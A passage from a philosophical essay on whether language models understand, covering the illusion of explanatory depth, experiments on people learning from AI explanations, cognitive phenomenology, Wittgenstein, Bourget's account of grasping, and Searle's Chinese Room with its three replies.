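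Ylikoski thinks Trout relies too much on a general bias towards overconfidence, which other psychologists have disputed on methodological grounds. The illusion of explanatory depth is stronger evidence because it concerns explanation directly and doesn't depend on people being overconfident about everything. Ylikoski extends the illusion to scientists. Journals tell them how to present data and methods but not explanations. Often no expert already knows the answer, as one did for zips. Much of what a field understands is also spread among many people, so one scientist can't tell from their own feeling of understanding what a colleague knows.

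### What the feeling might still be good for

In *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009), Stephen Grimm replies to Trout that an explanation feels right when it fits what a person already believes about how the world works, so the feeling is reliable if those beliefs are accurate. A doctor who believes that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes fevers will feel that bleeding the patient makes sense, just as a doctor who knows about bacteria will feel that antibiotics do, but only the second will usually be right. The feeling works much like valid reasoning, which can also lead to false conclusions when it starts from false premises.

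Trout partly agrees with Grimm. According to Norton, Trout ended the 2010 talk by saying that scientists had largely correct theories from the seventeenth century on, so the feeling of understanding began to accompany true explanations. They disagree about how much credit the feeling deserves. Trout thinks it accompanies true explanations only because the theories are accurate, and that we need other evidence to know they are. Grimm can answer that the feeling can be reliable even if a person hasn't first proved their background beliefs, just as people can trust their eyes without studying optics.

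Grimm's defence seems right for a specialist working within a well-tested theory, but it applies less well to the experiments. People who can't explain how a zip works usually have too few beliefs about it rather than false ones, and their feeling of understanding doesn't reflect what is missing. Sloman and Rabb's volunteers couldn't have had good or bad beliefs about phenomena the researchers had made up. The quality of someone's background beliefs may indicate whether an explanation that feels right is likely to be true, but not how much of it they have grasped.

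Henk de Regt answers Trout by separating the feeling of understanding from intelligibility. With Dennis Dieks (2005), he proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. One example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Someone who finds it intelligible can see that heating a gas in a closed container makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Scientists need this ability to build explanations, whatever they feel while using it, and it can be tested. But in defending understanding this way, de Regt concedes most of what Trout says about the feeling.

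Another defence is that the feeling is useful even when it is poor evidence. Alison Gopnik compares the satisfaction of finding an explanation to an orgasm, because both reward people for doing something that benefits them in the long run. Dartez (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Resonance*, argues that when an explanation "resonates", it fits with things a person knows but isn't currently conscious of. Resonance adds only a little justification for believing the explanation, but it gives people a reason to keep working on a theory they don't yet understand. Dartez acknowledges that an explanation might also resonate with false beliefs, in which case Grimm's condition isn't met.

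Ylikoski reports that Keil gives the feeling nearly the opposite function, which is to signal when people know enough to stop looking. People don't have time to understand everything about even a simple device like a can opener, so a rough signal is useful. The feeling can serve both functions if a promising hint of understanding keeps people looking and a full sense of it lets them stop. But C. Thi Nguyen, in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), points out that anyone who can produce the full sense artificially can make people stop too soon. A conspiracy theory does this by giving a simple explanation of everything at once.

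### Crediting a machine with understanding

People use the feeling that words make sense to judge both their own understanding and that of whoever produced the words. Judging other people this way usually works, because it is hard to keep up a sensible conversation about something one doesn't understand. It is less reliable when the words may have come from a program.

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and rearranged what the person had typed. If someone wrote "It seems that you hate me", a rule found "you" and "me", kept the word between them, "hate", and put it into a stock question to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" The reply made sense because most of its content came from the person.

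Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because patients assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient doesn't conclude that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few messages with it. Her request doesn't show that she thought it understood her, since people also want privacy to write a diary. But Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human.

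People are harder to fool with ELIZA today, and its poor replies are only part of the reason. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a person and a program for five minutes and then say which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%. GPT-4o's replies make far more sense than ELIZA's, so coherence alone evidently doesn't persuade people that they are talking to a person. By 2025 people may even have taken a fluent, helpful answer as a sign of a machine.

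People may think that a program understands them even when they know it is a program, so a program can seem to understand without seeming human. Chen and colleagues report some evidence that people attribute experiences to AI systems and that this affects whether they think the systems understand. Readers also value a reply less when they know it came from a machine. In nine studies with 6,282 people, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) had participants read AI-written replies to accounts of emotional experiences. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The replies were equally coherent in both cases, so readers were judging more than the words. Whether people treat experience as necessary for understanding is a separate question from whether it is necessary.

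### Learning from fluent explanations

A reader who doesn't think a model understands anything may still feel that its explanation has made them understand. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that AI will worsen the illusion of explanatory depth. People may mistake what they can easily look up for what they know, or take a shallow explanation for a deep one if they regard the source as an authority. The prediction is plausible, and several recent experiments bear on it.

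In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to test questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when the explanations were in its usual style. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. People overestimated the accuracy less when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence. This resembles Oskamp's result, with a model's explanation in place of the patient's life story.

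*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) measured people's confidence in their own performance rather than in the model. In the first of its two studies, 246 people used ChatGPT to help with 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison group working without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. Some of the overestimate may have been ordinary overconfidence, since people also misjudge their scores on such tests when they work without help.

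A school experiment comes closer to testing understanding. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey mathematics practice problems, with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those with only their notes and textbook. On an exam taken afterward without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than the other group, but they didn't think they had learned any less. A version of the chatbot that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

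People don't always overestimate how much they have learned from AI. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) had people learn about practical topics, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links. Those who used the model wrote shorter and more generic advice afterwards. They also felt that they had learned less, which was consistent with the advice they wrote. Perhaps reading a summary took so little effort that they didn't mistake it for studying, whereas the Turkish students had a page of correctly solved problems in front of them.

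These results don't yet show that AI is worse in this respect than other sources of clear explanations. Showing that would require comparing AI explanations with equally fluent ones by people, then testing what readers could work out for themselves. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes much the same problem with online videos, where viewers tend to assume that they understand why something happens because they can follow what happens on the screen.

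The models in these experiments are also older than the best current ones, which make fewer mistakes. That makes it more reasonable to trust an answer, but not more reasonable for the reader to feel that they understand it. Similarly, the student who memorised the fire investigator's explanation had good reason to believe it, but not to feel that they understood the fire.

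## Whether understanding requires conscious experience

Understanding could be conscious even though people often feel that they understand something when they don't. Similarly, love may involve feelings even though people misjudge whether they are in love. Some philosophers hold that nobody fully understands a claim without being conscious of its meaning. If they are right, a language model that isn't conscious lacks at least part of understanding, however well it explains and translates.

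### Two men listening to the news

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson describes Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the same news broadcast in French. The same sounds reach both men, but their experiences are very different. Jacques might hear that railway workers are going on strike, while Jack hears a stream of noise. Strawson thinks that Jacques has an experience of understanding in addition to his experience of the sounds. In *Cognitive phenomenology*, he describes it as the experience of words "as meaning something".

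Hardly anyone denies that the two men have different experiences, but sceptics think the difference can be explained without a special experience of meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology*, they hold that thinking seems to have a feel of its own only because inner speech and mental images accompany it. Jacques may picture an empty platform, repeat a phrase to himself and feel annoyed about his journey. He also hears the sounds differently, since he can tell where one word ends and the next begins. Attention could explain more of the difference. Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet make this point about an expert on sparrows, who may see more in a sparrow than a novice does simply because she attends to different features.

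Strawson's example can't decide between these explanations, because Jack and Jacques may differ in all these ways. A better test compares one reader before and after they understand the same sentence. Most people who read "The old man the boats" first take "man" as a noun and think a word is missing. Then they notice that "man" can be a verb, and that the sentence means old people are crewing the boats. The reader and the words are the same as before, but a sceptic can answer that the pause in the reader's inner speech has moved from after "man" to after "old", and that the reader may now be picturing a crew.

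In *Phenomenal Contrast Arguments for Cognitive Phenomenology*, Chudnoff agrees that merely pointing to a difference, as Strawson does, is a fairly weak argument. Uriah Kriegel tried to remove the sensory differences by imagining a woman, Zoe, who has no sensory experience, but Chudnoff finds this problematic too. Chudnoff's own argument also describes what changes. Suppose someone reads that if *a* < 1, then 2 − 2*a* > 0, and wonders whether this is true. Then they see that when *a* is less than 1, 2*a* is less than 2, so subtracting it from 2 leaves something positive. According to Chudnoff, the reader now seems to be aware of an abstract fact, which no image or sound could present. This is harder to explain away as a sensory difference, since there is so little to picture. But a sceptic can still say that the reader runs through the steps in inner speech and feels satisfied. Philosophers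 who look for the extra experience in themselves give conflicting reports, and it is hard to see what else would settle the matter.

Strawson could be right that Jacques has a special experience of meaning when he hears the news, even if that experience isn't part of understanding it. The experience might result from his understanding, as sweating results from running. Alternatively, the sceptics could be right that there is no such experience, even if understanding requires consciousness of a more ordinary kind.

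### Going on with a series

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that understanding doesn't consist in any experience. Many of his examples in sections 138 to 184 concern people learning to continue a series of numbers. In one of them, A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B tries to find the rule, and suddenly B says, "Now I can go on." Several things could have happened just before. B may have tried out formulas until one fitted, such as

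aₙ = n² + n − 1.

B may have noticed that the differences between the numbers were 4, 6, 8 and 10, without thinking of a formula. Or B may simply have recognised the series, or written down 41 without a word, perhaps with a brief feeling that this was easy. B can understand the series in each of these cases, but no experience is obviously common to all of them.

None of these experiences guarantees that B understands, either. The formula could come to mind in someone who has never learned how to use it, and B could say "Now I can go on" with complete confidence and then write 40. Wittgenstein thinks that when a formula has just occurred to B, circumstances such as having learned algebra and used such formulas before justify what B says. Chen and colleagues treat him as a forerunner of accounts based on abilities, because he denied that using a word properly requires having anything in particular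 in one's head.

Wittgenstein makes a similar point about reading. Suppose a drug makes a fluent reader feel that they are reciting from memory while they read a text they have never seen. We would still say that they are reading. Now suppose a drug makes someone look at invented marks and speak as if reading them, with all the usual feelings. Wittgenstein expected people to disagree about whether this is reading. But the marks have no meaning, so the speaker clearly hasn't understood them.

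He also points out that understanding doesn't last in the way that experiences do. Someone can have been in pain without a break since yesterday, but it would be odd to say they have understood a word continuously since then, as though they might have stopped when they fell asleep.

These examples show that understanding doesn't require any particular experience, and that the feeling of being able to go on isn't enough for it. But everyone in them is conscious, so they don't show that something with no experiences could understand. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can accept that B is conscious of a formula on one occasion and of the differences on another.

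In the second part of the book, Wittgenstein asks what someone would be missing if they couldn't experience the meaning of a word. They wouldn't follow the request to say "till" and mean it as a verb, and they wouldn't feel a word turn into mere sound when they repeated it ten times, as most people do. In other notes he calls this person "meaning-blind" and suspects that they wouldn't lose much, because the experience seems to have little to do with how people use words. They could still till a field when asked, and could distinguish this use of "till" from the one in "wait till Friday".

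A meaning-blind person might lose more when reading poetry. Wittgenstein distinguishes understanding a sentence well enough to put it in other words from understanding it as something that no other words could replace. A meaning-blind person could paraphrase a poem accurately but might not see why the paraphrase can't replace it. So the experience of meaning may be part of understanding a poem even if it adds nothing to understanding an instruction.

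### Accepting a claim and grasping it

Wittgenstein's examples are mostly about feelings that come with understanding, and they don't obviously refute the view Bourget (2015) defends in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*. Bourget distinguishes grasping a claim from merely believing it, and proposes that to grasp a claim at a given moment is to have a conscious experience with that claim as its content. This doesn't require feeling that one understands, and a person could have that feeling without grasping anything. Bourget adds that someone asleep can still grasp a claim in the sense that they are disposed to become conscious of it when it matters, which answers Wittgenstein's point about understanding a word overnight.

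Bourget's main example is Jane, who has smoked for over fifteen years and is fully informed about the dangers. She stops only when a colleague who also smokes develops lung cancer. The news shouldn't have changed her estimate of the risk, because she already knew that some of her acquaintances who smoke would probably get cancer. According to Bourget, she now grasps a danger that she had only believed in. Similarly, a child can learn at school that the Sun has about 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth, and grasp this better after picturing an apple seed next to a basketball.

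The main alternative is that grasping a claim means being able to draw the right conclusions from it and act on them, which is close to Grimm's view of what it is to understand a system. Bourget has four objections:

1. It is hard to say how many conclusions a person must be able to draw. Every claim has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many, so if grasping depended on the proportion, everyone's grasp of everything would be zero.
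2. Drawing conclusions isn't enough. Someone told that the Sun's volume is 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres can infer that it is bigger than a house and would make a bad tennis ball. But if the exponent were 19, nothing else in their mind would be different.
3. It isn't necessary either. Someone looking at a rectangular page grasps its shape perfectly, even if they can't work out that two identical triangles would make the same shape.
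4. If grasping a danger just means being disposed to act on it, then it explains nothing to say that Jane stopped smoking because she had grasped the danger.

The first objection is the weakest, because nobody has to count consequences. We don't judge drivers by the proportion of the world's roads they could drive on, and Hills's account of understanding requires only a short list of abilities. But Bourget is right that it is hard to say in general which conclusions matter. The fourth objection also seems too strong. Saying that Jane became disposed to act on what she knew about smoking explains something, because it rules out her having stopped because cigarettes had become too expensive. Bourget's theory also needs to explain why being conscious of a danger should make anyone act on it. He suggests that consciousness may drive rational behaviour generally, but accepts that a full explanation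 would require a better theory of consciousness than we have.

Jane may also have stopped because she was upset or frightened. Bourget agrees that emotions can change behaviour directly, but thinks such experiences more typically work by improving a person's grasp of the facts. He draws a comparison with charity appeals, where a picture of one hungry person moves people more than a statistic about millions. The emotional response is part of what needs explaining in that case, and he thinks the picture causes it because people can grasp what the picture shows.

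A more serious difficulty is that the comparison of the Sun to a basketball and the Earth to an apple seed is inaccurate. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, so its volume is roughly 109³, or 1,300,000, times as large. A basketball is about 24 centimetres wide, so the Earth next to it should be about 2.2 millimetres wide, and a typical apple seed has several times the volume of a ball that size. Few people who picture the two would notice the error, and they would still feel they had grasped the ratio. Bourget allows for such errors by saying that, strictly speaking, people who use the model grasp a vaguer claim than the one in the textbook. But then someone who can calculate with the number 109 seems to understand the textbook's sentence better than someone who vividly pictures a seed.

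Bourget accepts that people grasp very little about large numbers and mostly follow rules for writing them. It is obvious that 7 × 100 = 700, but not that 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, although this is the same equation in binary notation. If people grasped the numbers themselves, he argues, both would be equally obvious. That seems right, but accountants and astronomers plainly understand sentences about large numbers. Grasping in Bourget's sense is therefore too demanding a criterion for understanding language, though it may well be a valuable addition to it.

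The theory also depends on the disputed experiences that Strawson described, since a person could hardly grasp that a conclusion follows from its premises if all experience were sensory. Bourget suggests that many such experiences go unnoticed because the brain has little need to keep track of them. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a person's failure to find the experience would then be only weak evidence against the theory.

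McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, accepts Bourget's arguments but gives a different account of the experience. McSweeney holds that people grasp something when they match what they are thinking about with what their experience presents to them, which Mary could do for red only after seeing it. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, a scale model of the Sun. They leave open whether such pictures deepen people's existing understanding or give them a different kind, perhaps one that requires consciousness.

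### The man in the Chinese Room

The most famous argument that computers don't understand language comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) and is often taken to be about consciousness. The paper criticises the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't include that detail.

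Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call his replies answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands in the ordinary way.

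His argument has three premises:

1. If running a certain program were enough to understand Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man doesn't understand Chinese.

It follows that running the program isn't enough for understanding. Searle allows the program to be any program, so he concludes that no program is enough by itself.

Premise 1 only states the claim that Searle is attacking. Premise 2 is disputable, because the man might be only part of what runs the program. Premise 3 seems plainly true, and Searle calls it "quite obvious", but it could be true for several reasons. The man might lack acquaintance with what the symbols stand for, not know how they relate to the world, or have no sense that they mean anything. The table separates these reasons by varying the example.

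| Person | Acquainted with hamburgers | Knows what the symbols stand for | Feels that the symbols make sense | Understands the story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searle in the room | yes | no | no | no |
| Searle, after taking a drug that makes the symbols feel meaningful | yes | no | yes | no |
| A Chinese speaker who has only read about hamburgers | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A Chinese speaker to whom familiar words have come to feel like mere marks | yes | yes | no | apparently yes |

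Searle knows what hamburgers look and taste like, so lack of acquaintance can't be what keeps him from understanding. Someone who agrees with Russell could add that the speaker who has only read about hamburgers is still acquainted with the look and taste of bread and meat. So the example shows only that the argument doesn't depend on acquaintance, not that acquaintance is never necessary. The feeling of coherence doesn't explain premise 3 either, since the drug would change how the symbols feel to Searle, but he still wouldn't know what they mean. If the speaker in the last row can still say what happened to the hamburger and why the man left, it seems more natural to say that they understand the story and have lost the feeling, though a defender of felt coherence might deny that they understand.

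The argument therefore depends mainly on the man's ignorance of how the symbols relate to the world. Searle says much the same when he contrasts knowing that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers with knowing only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The man knows how some of the symbols relate to one another, as does the learner with Harnad's Chinese dictionary, but neither knows what any of them are about.

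Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* points out that Searle later described his 1980 argument differently. In 2010 he wrote that it had shown running a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality", where intentionality is the property of being about something. The original argument concerns only intentionality. Nonzero slightly overstates this by saying the 1980 paper never mentions consciousness. Searle mentions it in passing, but none of his premises refers to it.

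The man's sense that he understands nothing still matters because it is how he and the reader know that premise 3 is true. It is good evidence, since people are rarely wrong about whether they can follow a language at all, but it is evidence only about him. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may credit only a Chinese speaker with understanding partly because the speaker's experience differs from the man's.

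### Three replies

Searle discusses several replies. The systems reply, which he had met at Berkeley, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the batches of symbols and his scrap paper, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system can't understand it either, because it is part of him.

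The man's sense that he understands nothing doesn't show that there is no understanding in his head. Part of a person's brain works out how far away things are by comparing the images from the two eyes, even if the person knows no geometry. So a process inside someone can do things that they have no idea how to do. If the memorised program did amount to a second understanding in the same head, the man might be completely unaware of it.

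However, Searle is right that this doesn't show that the system does understand. Its correct answers can't settle the matter, because the argument is about whether correct answers and a program are enough. He adds that people can describe digestion as information processing too, in which case his stomach would also understand. This is less persuasive, because nobody can ask a stomach about a story, and defenders of the reply can require a system to do more than run some program.

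The size of the program also matters. A language model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about two trillion multiplications and additions per token. If the man did one of these every second, a single token would take him over 60,000 years. Running such a program would be very unlike the scene people easily imagine, in which a man shuffles cards in a room and they feel sure that nothing there understands Chinese.

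The robot reply, from Yale, is that a computer could understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle first points out that anyone who gives this reply admits that manipulating symbols isn't enough, since the robot adds causal connections to the world. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the robot's arms, but the man knows nothing about this and still understands only the rules.

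Here the man's ignorance seems much less important. In the original room, only the people outside connected the symbol for a hamburger to hamburgers. In the robot, hamburgers regularly cause the symbol to appear, and the symbol helps the robot find them. The man doesn't know this, but no single cell in a Chinese speaker's brain knows what it responds to either. To reject the reply, Searle needs to show that such connections are never enough for understanding unless something inside the robot knows about them, and the man's ignorance doesn't show that.

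The brain simulator reply, from Berkeley and MIT, is that a program could copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as they answer questions about a story. If the speaker understands, it seems the program must too. In response, Searle imagines the man operating the valves in a huge network of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to one in the brain. He says neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because they copy only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to produce mental states.

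Searle doesn't say what this power is. He compares it to photosynthesis, which might or might not be possible without chlorophyll. He allows that Martians with different brains could have it, and he thinks some machines can understand, since he regards people as machines of a certain kind. But the pipes don't give an independent reason to think that the pattern is insufficient. Anyone who thinks that understanding depends on how a brain is organised will say that the pipes understand, strange as that sounds. A description of a brain as wet tissue passing salts across membranes wouldn't sound much like understanding either, so people who share Searle's reaction may partly be reacting to the plumbing.

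When Searle considers combining all three replies, he concedes that if a robot with a simulated brain behaved just like a person, it would be rational and even irresistible to credit it with mental states, until we found out that it was following a program. So he accepts behaviour as evidence of understanding, but thinks that knowing how the behaviour came about can overturn that evidence. People who say that a language model's answers are only predictions often reason the same way.

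### Rules that nobody wrote

Programmers wrote the rules in Searle's room, and he says that any meaning the symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who write and use the program. But nobody writes the rules of a language model. Its weights come from many small corrections during training, and researchers have to investigate afterwards what its internal states represent. The rule book as Searle describes it also just matches one string of shapes with another, while the small model that learned Othello kept a record of the board that no programmer had put there.

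Nonzero argues that these differences defeat Searle's argument. Searle thought that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that they have rules for combining symbols but nothing that gives the symbols meaning. According to Nonzero, language models do have semantics, because they place words in a space where "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". But the contrast with the room is somewhat less sharp than this suggests, because Schank's program also stored information about what usually happens in restaurants, which Searle called the script. And the space represents how words relate to one another, which by Newman's argument doesn't determine what they are about.

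Nonzero anticipates that objection and answers that many models can now recognise an apple through a phone's camera. This is the robot reply again, in a version that people can try. It is stronger than it was in 1980, when no system could look at an apple, name it and suggest a dessert, but Searle's answer to it doesn't depend on how well the robot performs.

How the program came about also doesn't affect the premises of the original argument. A trained network is still a set of calculations, and a man who carried them all out by hand would not come to understand Chinese. But Searle's explanation that all the apparent meaning is in the minds of programmers and users is less plausible for a trained network. The alternatives are that some of the meaning comes from the people who wrote its training texts, as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest, or that some of it is in the network itself.

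### Explaining, using and experiencing

According to Defays's *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three things that people may mean by understanding something: being able to explain it, being able to use it appropriately, for example in drawing inferences, or having the subjective experience of understanding it. Chalmers gave a talk on varieties of understanding at a summer school in Montreal, and the announcement, UQAM's *Stochastic Parrots or Emergent Reasoners* (2024), also connects understanding with whether AI systems are conscious and whether they matter morally.

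Using a word or idea correctly, being able to explain it and feeling that you understand it don't always go together. Most native speakers use "the" correctly but couldn't explain the rules for it. A student may be able to explain the sunk cost fallacy and still commit it, and Rozenblit and Keil's volunteers felt that they understood zips but couldn't explain them. So a system without consciousness could have a good deal of what people call understanding. It could explain why wool shrinks, work out how to wash a garment that no label mentions, and notice and correct a mistake in its own advice. It couldn't have the experience that Jacques has when he follows the news.

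Defays describes how, in 2023, Thibaut Giraud asked a language model trained only on text to draw a sheep in a simple graphics language. The drawing was recognisable. The model had to use information from its training text about how a sheep's parts fit together, though that text may also have included code for similar drawings. Defays concludes that understanding may not require consciousness or a body, "at least not entirely". The example supports this if explaining and using are enough for some kind of understanding. Bourget could accept everything Defays says about the drawing and still deny that the model grasps what a sheep is.

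Nonzero suggests a definition of understanding that doesn't require finding out whether a machine is conscious. Under this definition, a system understands if it processes information in broadly the way human brains do when people have the experience of understanding. Researchers would use people's experience to identify the relevant brain processes, but the machine wouldn't need to have that experience. This would let researchers investigate whether a machine understands, although they know too little about those brain processes to say how similar the machine's would have to be.

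Chalmers's distinction doesn't quite capture what Searle thought was missing from the room. Searle's complaint in 1980 was that the symbols aren't about anything, so on his view more than the experience is missing. The man's answers could include explanations, and they use the symbols appropriately as far as anyone outside can tell. But in Searle's sense, a system uses a word only if it uses the word to talk about something, and correct answers don't settle whether it does. Experience also covers more than one thing. Defays says that understanding "slippery" partly means having nearly fallen. That is acquaintance with slipping, which differs from the experience of hearing the word as meaningful. Jack could have the acquaintance without that experience when he hears the French word for "slippery".

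Consciousness alone wouldn't give a system understanding of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions that a robot might be conscious in the way an animal is without understanding any language, and that a program might produce understanding without consciousness. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues for the first point with the example of someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws each sign deliberately, but the signs mean something only to other people. Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious language model wouldn't necessarily mean anything by its words.

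The example is convincing, but it doesn't count against Bourget, who requires consciousness of what the signs mean and not just of their shapes. Krzanowski thinks that a system also needs beliefs that can be right or wrong for the system itself, and that current models have none because their training rewards only statistical accuracy. He adds that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent. That is probably true, but a model trained on nonsense about sheep couldn't draw a sheep, so his point shows only that fluency is poor evidence of meaning.

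Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that computation may not be enough for consciousness, which may depend on being alive. If Seth and Bourget are both right, no program running on an ordinary computer grasps anything it says. Both views are controversial, though, and rejecting either one avoids this conclusion. Chen and colleagues suggest that certain experiences, as in their example of love, may be necessary for acquiring some kinds of understanding without being part of them. If so, a system that couldn't have those experiences would still lack those kinds of understanding.

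Asking a model whether it understands is unlikely to help. When asked in February 2026, ChatGPT answered, "No. I predict patterns based on training data." Defays gives this answer little weight, because people are unreliable about their own minds and developers train models not to claim consciousness. A "yes" from a model trained to say so would be no more reliable. Searle can rely on the report of the man in the Chinese room that he understands no Chinese, because the man gives it in English, which everyone agrees he understands.
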